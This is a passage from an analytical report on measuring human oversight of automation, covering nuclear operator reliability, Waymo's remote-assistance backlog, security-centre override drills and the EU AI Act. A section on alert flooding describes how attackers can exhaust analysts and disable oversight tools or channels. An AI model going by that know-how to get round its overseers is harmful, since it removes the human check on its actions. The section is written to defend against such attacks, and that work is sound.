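In 2004 a panel of six experts considered how much extra time to allow for such difficulties. In one scenario, a fire threatened a cooling system, and two operators had to pull circuit breakers and close a valve in different rooms. The panel assumed that this took 24 minutes in a demonstration. The experts estimated that it would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration and 5 to 14 minutes in their estimates.

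The panel eventually recommended that the available time be at least twice the demonstrated time, which it thought would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure". The NRC later discontinued the rule it had been drafting, and its guidance includes the factor of two only as an illustration. The panel was reasoning about a probability, but a rule based on its advice would have been a pass/fail test of whether the available time was at least double.

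### Human reliability analysis

A pass-or-fail rule treats every action the same, however much it matters. In its replies to comments on the fire guidance, the NRC argued that a rule that cannot rank actions by their importance to risk has to cover all of them. Human reliability analysis makes ranking possible. It estimates the probability that people will fail at an action, and engineers combine this with the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other equipment to calculate the whole plant's risk.

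The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Boring and Gertman describe its main steps:

1. Divide the action into subtasks and draw a tree of the ways it can succeed or fail.
2. Look up a failure probability for each subtask in the handbook's tables.
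3. Adjust it for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience.
4. Adjust it again if failing one subtask makes it more likely that the next will fail too.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in failure, then add the results.

The fourth step can change the answer considerably. Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times, and a colleague checking it independently would miss the error once in ten. The chance of an uncorrected error is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. But a colleague who trusts the operator may barely look. SPAR-H, a simplified method based on THERP, has formulas for this. If $P$ is the colleague's chance of failing independently, strong dependence raises it to

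$$\frac{1+P}{2} = \frac{1+0.1}{2} = 0.55.$$

The chance of an uncorrected error rises to 0.0055, because the second person now catches only 45% of the errors instead of 90%.

SPAR-H also grades the effect of time. It starts with a 1% chance that operators fail to diagnose a problem, then multiplies this by factors for eight influences, including stress, training and the time available. If the other seven are at their normal values, the chance of failure varies with the time available as follows.

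| Time available | Multiplier | Chance of failing to diagnose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | None; failure is certain | 100% |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 10% |
| Nominal | 1 | 1% |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The method is quick to use, but the estimated probability of failure is ten times as high if an analyst classes the time as "barely adequate" instead of "nominal". The probabilities look much more precise than the five categories they are based on.

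### Response curves from simulators

In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute collected more than 1,000 data points on operators' response times by observing crews from six plants in simulators. The resulting method uses the same lognormal curve as the earlier model of drivers' takeover times.

For pressurised-water reactors, the method uses an average $\sigma$ (the spread of the logarithms) of 0.57 for actions that operators should take as soon as a cue appears, which is similar to the spread among drivers. If a crew typically takes 5 minutes to respond and has 15 minutes to act, the curve gives a 2.7% chance that it responds too late.

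However, the method's lower and upper bounds for $\sigma$ are 0.26 and 0.88. The chance of a late response is about 1 in 80,000 at the lower bound and about 1 in 9 at the upper bound. A crew's typical response time is therefore a poor guide to how often it will be dangerously slow.

The experiments showed a strong relationship between time and failure to respond when time was short, but did not support the other factors the researchers examined. Boring and Gertman consider the method overly optimistic when time is not the main constraint, presumably because its curve keeps falling towards zero as the available time grows. The institute therefore developed a second method for identifying reasons operators might fail even with plenty of time, such as a misleading instrument or a missed step in a procedure.

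In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but the indicator lights did not show its true position. The operators misunderstood what was happening and used working controls to cut off the replacement coolant. This made the situation worse, and part of the reactor core melted. More time might not have helped the operators if the lights had remained misleading.

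Analysts now have many methods to choose from. In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each, according to *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021). The agency's staff developed the IDHEAS family of methods in response.

With THERP, an analyst matches a task to an entry in a table, whereas IDHEAS has the analyst look more closely at why an operator might fail. In the NRC version for control-room crews, the analyst maps how a crew should respond and models uncertainty about time. The failure probabilities still come from experts, who estimated them through a structured process. The 2022 version has separate estimates for mistakes and for running out of time. It comes with software and the human-error data behind its calculations, so NRC staff and others can check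 an analyst's work more easily.

### A probability and a verdict for the same action

Licensing combines the two approaches. Under the NRC review plan, staff examine operator actions credited in the accident analysis and those identified as important in the plant's risk analysis. An action can therefore be selected for review because of a probability and then have to pass a comparison of the time operators need with the time available.

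The probability adds information missing from the verdict. Suppose operators fail at one action 1% of the time but need it only once in 10,000 years, and fail at another 0.1% of the time but need it once in ten years. Both actions might pass the timing test, yet the second leads to a failed intervention 100 times as often. If the consequences are similar, an engineer who can afford to automate only one should probably choose the second.

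The verdict gives the applicant a requirement that an inspector can watch real crews meet or fail. Nobody can directly observe a failure rate of one in a thousand in a handful of simulator runs, and analysts might reasonably disagree about it. A fixed test also prevents an applicant from using an optimistic probability to excuse a crew that is too slow.

### Smaller crews and several reactors

Automation lets a plant run with fewer people, but Bainbridge warned that those who remain may find it harder to intervene. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this problem the "automation conundrum", a concept from Mica Endsley.

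Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 12 articles from several industries, so their paper supports the general concern but does not measure how much automation harms a nuclear crew. One of the articles, on monitoring ships from shore, found that experienced operators were better at assessing a situation and handling several alarms. This suggests a company should be careful about replacing a large, experienced crew with a small team that has only supervised automation.

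The NRC's review plan treats both too much and too little work as a risk. It notes growing interest in crews smaller than US regulations normally require, and lists monitoring several units as an issue for small modular reactors. An applicant who wants a smaller crew should look for the conditions that would challenge that crew most, such as an accident combined with failed displays. The crew must complete its tasks correctly and on time, and its workload must leave room for further complications. The first hour is typically the hardest, because extra staff may not have arrived.

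### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo already has remote staff who support many cars at once. A driverless taxi that is unsure what to do can send a question to a "fleet response" agent, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The car still does the driving.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

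Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a person a confirmation request before crossing. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals in one day. It also acknowledged that a spike in these requests had created a backlog and that the delayed responses had added to congestion in some cases. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

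The city's account is more troubling. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

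These figures are consistent with Waymo's, because a car can cross several junctions and then stall at the next. But the 7,000 crossings are weak evidence of how well the remote support worked, since many may not have needed it.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems largely right, although the cars' frequent requests for confirmation were also a design choice. Waymo said it had introduced the checks early on out of caution and they had worked in smaller outages.

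Faster answers from remote staff would not have solved every problem. The outage also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and staff cannot help a car without a connection to it. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. On at least 63 occasions, someone had to retrieve a car in person.

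### How a backlog grows

Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo has 20 remote staff who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits five minutes while the staff clear those ahead of it.

More generally, if $\lambda$ requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer $C$, a request that arrives $t$ minutes into the surge waits

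$$W = \frac{(\lambda - C)\,t}{C} \text{ minutes}.$$

If a stopped car becomes a serious obstruction after two minutes, the staff reach the requests from the first four minutes in time, but not later ones. The response time $R$ in $P(R < B)$ now includes the time spent waiting behind other cars. The staff are as attentive and skilled in the tenth minute as in the first, so a camera that scored each person's readiness would not detect the problem.

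Waiting times also rise before the staff reach their limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varying handling times with an average of 30 seconds, gives the following waits with the same staff of 20.

| Requests per minute | Average wait before someone answers |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second |
| 38 | 23 seconds |
| 60 | Grows by about 30 seconds every minute |

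At 38 requests a minute, the staff are busy 95% of the time and have almost no spare capacity for a surge. A team that looks slightly too large on an ordinary day may therefore be about the right size.

A small team can serve a large fleet only because the cars usually need help at different times. If 1,200 cars each send one request an hour, the staff receive 20 requests a minute, half of the 40 they can handle. If a power cut makes each car send three requests an hour, the staff receive 60 a minute. There is one person for every 60 cars in both cases, so this ratio is of little use without knowing how often the cars send requests in an emergency.

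The delay also continues after the surge ends. If the surge lasts ten minutes and the rate then drops back to 20 a minute, the staff need another ten minutes to clear the 200 waiting requests.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. The company said it was giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. In the example, halving the surge to 30 requests a minute would prevent a lasting backlog, whereas handling all 60 would take more than 30 staff.

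The disadvantage is that cars make more decisions without a person checking them. Whether this matters depends partly on how often staff used to correct the cars. If they nearly always approved a car's proposal, they had little causal responsibility in Douer and Meyer's sense, and the checks mostly caused delay. But the checks could still be worth keeping if the rare corrections prevented crashes. The number of successful crossings doesn't show how many corrections staff made.

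According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at the hearing and described further changes, including more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Prioritising a car that is blocking an ambulance is sensible, but it makes other cars wait longer unless Waymo also adds staff or reduces requests. City officials complained that the company had been slow to respond to the emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote staff it had relative to its fleet, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity.

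Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. The nuclear approach to small crews could be a useful model. A regulator could require a company to show, in a timed test with a margin, that its minimum staff can handle the largest surge it might plausibly face. The company could run the test with simulated requests, without stranding any cars.

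The test should also include a loss of communications. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the plant's power, and the crews lost all the instruments and controls in the control room. Boring and Gertman acknowledge that human reliability methods have traditionally left out severe damage to infrastructure and accidents that affect several reactors at once. A robotaxi company faces a similar risk when the same power cut leaves its cars needing help and disconnects them from the people who could give it. The cars need to be able to leave the junction and park by themselves, because hundreds of cars stopping where they are can block a city even if each stop is safe.

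## Security operations: measuring whether an analyst could have intervened

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Like Waymo's remote staff, its analysts work through a queue that machines fill. Detection software raises an alert when something looks suspicious, such as one account logging in from two distant countries within an hour. An analyst then identifies the computer and person involved, decides whether the event is harmless, and either closes the case or escalates it.

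Most alerts are false alarms, and there are too many to check. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Vectra sells detection software, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

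When an attack is real, the security operations centre has to contain it, for example by disconnecting an infected server or disabling stolen accounts. Software can do this within seconds, before the attacker gets any further, but disconnecting a healthy server by mistake shuts down a legitimate service. An organisation that automates containment therefore needs to know whether an analyst could stop or reverse a mistake in time.

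Practitioners disagree about how much an analyst's ability to intervene matters. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is fair for one account but weak when a system could lock every account in a company. A manager in the same study described an AI model that kept flagging nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night also look like data theft.

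### Four control states

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a framework for auditing automated containment. The name comes from "operational design domain", the term vehicle rules use for the conditions in which an automated system may drive. A security operations centre using SecODD declares in advance which actions its software may take, on which systems, at what times and with what kinds of data. It might let the software isolate a test computer but forbid it to revoke every account in the company.

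At any moment, the software is in one of four control states.

| Control state | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action, which a person must approve |
| Reversible automated | Act alone if the centre can undo the action within a set time, such as quarantining one computer |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions that the centre has authorised in advance and must review afterwards |
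| Halt | Almost nothing, because the centre has suspended it |

Like the levels of driving automation, these states describe the division of work and not the person's readiness. SecODD therefore adds the intervention probability:

$$P_{\text{int}}(s,t) = P(\text{qualified override within } \tau \mid s, t),$$

where $s$ is the control state, $t$ is the time and $\tau$ is the limit that the centre sets. Unlike $p$ in *Flip-Team*, this covers the whole override. It also differs from $P(R < B)$, because the centre chooses $\tau$, while the emergency determines the time budget $B$. A centre that allows itself ten minutes can report an excellent intervention probability even if the damage is complete after one.

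The meaning of an override also depends on the state. In the advisory state, nothing happens unless the analyst acts. In the automated states, the software may have acted before anybody looks, so the analyst is often repairing a mistake rather than preventing it. Kang and colleagues measure override latency, the time an override takes, but they don't specify whether they start timing when the software decides to act, when it acts, or when an analyst sees the alert.

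### An override drill

A centre can estimate the probability from its logs or from drills. Suppose it sets a limit of 120 seconds and stages 100 mistaken containments, and analysts override 93 of them in time. The estimated intervention probability is 0.93. Suppose also that the override channel worked throughout the drill, but normally works only 98% of the time. If its failures are unrelated to how fast analysts respond, the estimate falls to

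$$0.93 \times 0.98 \approx 0.91.$$

Adding a second channel that also works 98% of the time and fails independently raises the chance that at least one works to 99.96%, which brings the estimate back to about 0.93. But two channels that rely on the same login system can fail together, for example after a mass revocation of accounts. SecODD requires at least two independent channels for halting the software.

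The audit then converts the graded measure into a pass or fail result. SecODD's test of human intervention requires the 95th percentile of override latency to be within the limit, so at least 95 of the 100 overrides must finish within 120 seconds. The centre fails because only 93 did. Operators can change the default 95% level.

A centre that completes 96 overrides in time passes the test, even though its intervention probability is only 0.94 when the unreliable channel is included. It would be safer to count an attempt through a failed channel as a late override.

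A centre near the threshold can also pass by luck. One that overrides 93% of mistakes in time over the long run would pass about 29% of such drills. An average can also hide a weak shift. If 70 of the overrides were by day and 30 at night, the 93 successes might be 69 by day (99%) and 24 at night (80%). SecODD's formula can account for this difference because the probability depends on $t$, but a single pooled test cannot. Applying the nuclear rule that every crew must pass with a margin would reveal the night shift's weakness.

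### A score for responsibility

After an incident, SecODD combines the intervention probability with two yes-or-no findings:

$$L = \alpha\,O + \beta\,(1-P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma\,V.$$

$O$ is 1 if the action was outside the declared limits and 0 otherwise. $V$ is 1 if the centre materially failed any of seven conditions, which include tamper-evident logs, independent testing and rehearsed overrides. Policymakers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A higher $L$ means more responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the software.

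If all three weights are 1, the centre in the example scores 0.09 for an action within its limits and 1.09 for one outside them. The graded term hardly matters in that comparison, but it would matter more with a larger $\beta$. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need calibration and that $L$ is not a formula for damages.

The score rises as the chance of intervention falls, which seems right because an organisation that gives its analysts no realistic chance to intervene shouldn't be able to blame them for not intervening. However, the score may count one weakness twice. Timely human review is one of the seven conditions, so a slow override could raise both the second and third terms.

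### A migration and a mass lockout

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical mistakes. In one, the software detects a burst of file renaming, which is typical of ransomware, on a critical server. It disconnects the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's programs use. But the renaming is part of an approved data migration, so the software has needlessly interrupted a service that customers use.

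The audit finds that the action was outside the declared limits because the organisation had not included the migration in them. The action passes the tests of evidence, human intervention and recovery. The proposed remedies are to return the software to the advisory state when it lacks information about planned changes, and to require two independent signs of ransomware before it acts.

Human intervention passes the test even though the outage happened, which is odd. The test shows that analysts can override quickly, but an analyst who saw the same renamed files might also have suspected ransomware and left the server disconnected. If everyone in a drill knows that the containment is a mistake, the drill tests only the last steps of an override. It would be more informative to mix real attacks with false alarms and record whether analysts override containment only for the false alarms.

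The classification is also questionable. The paper treats this action as reversible, but its example of a high-impact action is freezing such an account on a critical system. At that level, the audit would also include a check for recorded approval by two people, which the scenario doesn't mention.

In the other scenario, a clock is wrong after maintenance, so the system rejects valid one-time login codes, which depend on the time of day. The software classifies the burst of failed logins as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes every account in the organisation. This fails the test of human intervention because the software alerts a person only after acting. Kang and colleagues would bar the software from mass revocation and require two people to approve any high-impact action on accounts. During maintenance or a clock problem, the software would have to drop to advisory or halt, and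 the centre could use milder measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts.

Both scenarios are analytical. The researchers did not measure any deployed centre, and the passes and failures follow from their assumptions.

A similar lockout happened in April 2025. Microsoft found that it had been recording some users' login tokens by mistake, invalidated them as a precaution, and inadvertently generated alerts that those users' credentials might have leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes mass lockouts at various organisations. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is a first-hand report from a user who discovered the block on a Saturday morning, too late to prevent it, but got back in by resetting the password. Easy recovery can limit the harm when nobody had a chance to intervene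 beforehand, which is a good reason for SecODD to test recovery and the chance to intervene separately.

### Estimating capacity on a submarine

Conklin and colleagues want to estimate a submarine sailor's readiness continuously, whereas a drill measures it only on the day it is held. The sailor operates the combat system and, in their proposal, also monitors cyber alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. Some alerts indicate an intrusion, others concern outdated printer software, and some will never clear because they result from how the system was installed.

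Existing systems usually choose which alerts to send to a person based on the event's risk or the AI's confidence. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats the reviewer's capacity as constant. For a sailor on watch in a submarine, they propose lowering the estimated capacity as workload rises. Brain or heart sensors could measure workload but would be impractical on watch, so the proposal uses data that the submarine already records. Workload counts as high when a torpedo is in the water, more than 15 vessels are nearby, or there have been at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. It counts as low during training exercises.

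The system also estimates how exposed the submarine is to cyberattack, which rises when its external communications are active. It then chooses one of four depths of review for each alert:

- The AI handles the alert and keeps a record.
- The sailor checks the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning.
- The sailor checks all of the reasoning.
- A team on shore reviews the alert, if the submarine can contact it.

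When the crew is evading a torpedo and the vessel has no external connection, the system should hold back minor alerts. During a routine communications window, it should send the sailor more of them, because exposure is high and workload is low. If exposure and workload are both high, whether to send an alert depends on how important it is and whether help is available from shore.

This is a graded model with fairly coarse grades. It estimates the workload of the whole control room, so a sailor who has slept badly gets the same estimate as one who is rested. A cabin camera monitors the individual but doesn't measure how hard the situation is.

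Conklin and colleagues warn that if the AI in their own system handles more alerts whenever the sailor is busy, the sailor may learn to rubber-stamp its decisions. They therefore require the system to keep every hidden alert for later audit and to make the sailor review a sample at intervals. Their central hypothesis, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, is untested, and they would consider a negative result worth publishing.

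### Do analysts rubber-stamp?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's software for checking suspicious emails that employees report. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each. One group saw the software's verdicts and explanations, and a control group worked without them. The software had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works for Microsoft, created some by swapping its verdict and explanation.

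| Software's verdict | Analysts who agreed after seeing it | Control group reaching the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the software's "malicious" verdicts, but they were clearly less likely to question its "not malicious" verdicts. This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct. Questioning them less also made the analysts more accurate on harmless emails.

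Microsoft's product closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that reviewing them has little benefit, since analysts usually agree with the product's verdict. Suppose it clears 100 emails, of which five are malicious. Without review, all five get through. At the rates in the trial, analysts who see the verdict would catch about three of them, and analysts who don't would catch about four. Skipping the review may still be worthwhile, because it frees analysts for more dangerous emails. If analysts do review the emails, hiding the verdict until they have decided might help them catch more.

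Evidence from field studies is more mixed. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one security company asked GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with writing and with understanding technical data, such as unfamiliar commands. They kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from the Australian research agency, adds that they preferred evidence and context. But the data end in March 2024, and the model had no access to the company's internal systems, so the analysts had to investigate anyway.

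*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that investigates security tickets. It looks up evidence and drafts a report, but cannot change any system. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university's security centre for 14 months and built the assistant. In the last few months of that period, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets.

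Analysts tended either to keep a draft nearly whole or to rewrite most of it, a choice that Banstola and colleagues call "close to binary". In 59 cases the final report was at least 95% similar to the draft, and in 28 it was less than 75% similar. Even analysts who kept nearly all of the text often overruled the assistant. They deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets and its stated uncertainty on 26.

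Analysts closed as harmless 26 of the 40 cases that the assistant marked as uncertain. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this but the assistant lacked that information, so these cases are good examples of useful human oversight. However, the analysts only ever scaled back the assistant's recommendations and never added an action, and nobody independently checked whether their changes were right. Bono's trial suggests that missed attacks need closer checking than false alarms, because seeing a wrong all-clear made analysts much more likely to miss a malicious email, while seeing a wrong alarm had no clear effect.

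Analysts used the assistant far more once they could check its work quickly. In the first four weeks, when it reported its lookups as text, they brought it only three tickets. They brought it the other 105 after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources. A screenshot proves that the lookup happened, but not that the conclusion follows from it. In one case, the assistant looked up a piece of malware that an alert mentioned only as background information, then reported it as if it had been on the computer in question. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine even though the conclusion was wrong.

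Analysts' habits may also change as the software improves. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks from language models, and a few admitted they didn't always verify the output. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

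### Flooding the analysts with alerts

An attacker might deliberately exhaust the analysts' readiness. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes the human operator as a resource that cannot keep up with thousands of bogus alerts. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) compares overwhelming analysts with alerts to overloading a server with requests. The attacker sets off many alerts with feints and hides the real attack among them.

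The backlog grows the same way as Waymo's. If a team can handle 60 alerts an hour and 40 normally arrive, an attacker who triggers another 120 an hour creates a backlog of 100 alerts in the first hour. A real alert that arrives at the end of that hour can wait 100 minutes. The analysts can deal with the most serious alerts first, but the attacker can try to make the decoys look serious.

The effects of an alert flood might continue after it ends. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming them by severity, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. An analyst who suppresses a noisy class of alerts will not see a real alert of that class days later.

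Attackers can also target the means of intervention. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats human oversight as a target for attack. Disabling the overseers' software can deprive them of the information they need to understand the AI, and cutting their network connection can stop them from intervening. Understanding the AI and being able to intervene are two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

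One defence is to show analysts fewer alerts. The 2013 paper proposes detecting a flood and then reporting less, even if this means discarding alerts. *RADAMS* (2021) uses machine learning to make some categories of alert less noticeable, based on a model of human attention. Either method could hide the real attack along with the feints.

The submarine proposal has a similar problem. If the system counts a flood of alerts as workload, an attacker can raise the workload estimate and cause the system to hide more minor alerts. If it doesn't, it may overestimate the capacity of a sailor overwhelmed by them. Conklin and colleagues seem undecided. They exclude the volume of non-cyber alerts because an attacker might influence it, but elsewhere they list alert volume among the inputs.

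The submarine proposal and SecODD also differ on what the software should do when people can't keep up. In the submarine proposal, the AI takes on more of the work. SecODD implies less automation, because it authorises automated action only when a person can meaningfully intervene. An attacker could exploit either rule by flooding the analysts, to get alerts past them under the first or to switch off automatic containment just before the real attack under the second.

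A reasonable compromise would be to let the software keep isolating single computers during a flood of alerts, since analysts can undo that later, but to require human approval for anything that affects the whole organisation. The centre should also repeat its override drill with a simulated flood in the queue, because a team that completes 96 of 100 overrides on a quiet afternoon might complete only 60 under attack.

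## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will legally require human override for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Much security software is outside that class. *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples from the European Commission, counts software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only watches a power grid's network for intruders.

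Article 14 covers the design of the system, which is the job of the company that develops it and puts it on the market (the provider), while Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

### What the two articles require

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do:

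- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

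The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may otherwise organise its staff as it likes. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

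Most of these requirements have a part that an inspector can tick off and a part that comes in degrees.

| Requirement | Present or absent | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A manual and a monitoring display | How soon the overseer notices a fault |
| Awareness of automation bias | A warning or training course | How far the overseer still defers to the system |
| Interpret | An interpretation tool | How often the overseer reads the output correctly |
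| Disregard, override, reverse | A working control | How likely the overseer is to use it when needed |
| Stop | A working button | How quickly the system reaches a safe state |
| Competence and training | A certificate | How well the overseer copes with a rare fault |
| Authority | Written permission | How freely the overseer can use it in practice |
| Support | A named colleague to call | How much time and help the overseer really gets |

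People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The analysts in Bono's email trial knew that a few of the software's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, but seeing that verdict still made them more likely to miss a malicious email.

The strictest yes-or-no rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can see that two people signed, but it's harder to tell whether both checked the match. As in the earlier nuclear example, a second person who trusts the first will catch fewer errors.

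### The new dates and the missing standard

Neither article applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the start date is 2 August 2028.

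The whole Act was originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The standards matter because the Act gives no figures for how fast or how reliable an override must be. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, according to its research service, the Joint Research Centre. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first, which covers quality management. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard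 on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, was still a draft at that point. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list includes clauses on reaction timeframes, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also separates three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. If the final version makes providers state a reaction time and show that overseers can meet it, Article 14 would become much more like the nuclear rules for credited operator actions.

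That version may come quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which the standards bodies can skip the formal vote if the consultation is positive. They address comments in the next version, so a good objection to the clause on reaction times might have to wait until then.

### A stop button at a waterworks

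Suppose a water company uses an AI system to control its pumps and keep the pressure in its pipes within safe limits. The Commission counts AI pressure sensors in drinking-water networks as high-risk, and this system is presumably high-risk too.

One night a faulty sensor reports low pressure, and the system speeds up the pumps. A separate flow alarm sounds 90 seconds before a pipe will burst. The stop button works, but the operator's main screen shows only the system's wrong reading, so the operator has to find readings from two other stations before realising what is happening.

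The table gives the chance of stopping the pumps in time under this design and three improved ones. The times are invented. Response times include the time the pumps take to slow down and follow a lognormal distribution with a $\sigma$ of 0.57, the average spread for nuclear crews responding to a cue.

| Design | Time budget | Median response | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 s | 120 s | 31% |
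| All three readings on one screen | 90 s | 60 s | 76% |
| Earlier alarm | 180 s | 120 s | 76% |
| Both changes | 180 s | 60 s | 97% |

All four designs have the same stop button, so an inspector who checked only for the button would pass them all. But Article 14 as a whole seems to rule out the original design, because an operator who fails more than two-thirds of the time can't oversee the system effectively, and the screen makes anomalies hard to detect. The 76% designs are harder to judge because the Act doesn't define "effectively".

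The provider might argue that it is proportionate to expect less of the operator because a mechanical relief valve protects the pipe. That is a good defence if the valve exists and can cope with the excess pressure. The stop button also has to leave the network in a safe state. Cutting all the pumps at once can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes, so the button may need to slow them gradually, which takes up more of the 90 seconds.

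The water company has duties too. If a drill showed that its operators usually respond too late, the company would arguably have reason to consider the system a risk, and would then have to stop using it. More training would help only a little, since operators would still have to search for the readings.

All of this depends on the system being high-risk. The July amendment limits safety components to systems whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The same controller might fall outside the class if the provider sold it solely to save electricity, even though its operator would have the same 90 seconds. In the Commission's examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator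 to check.

### Capability and feasibility

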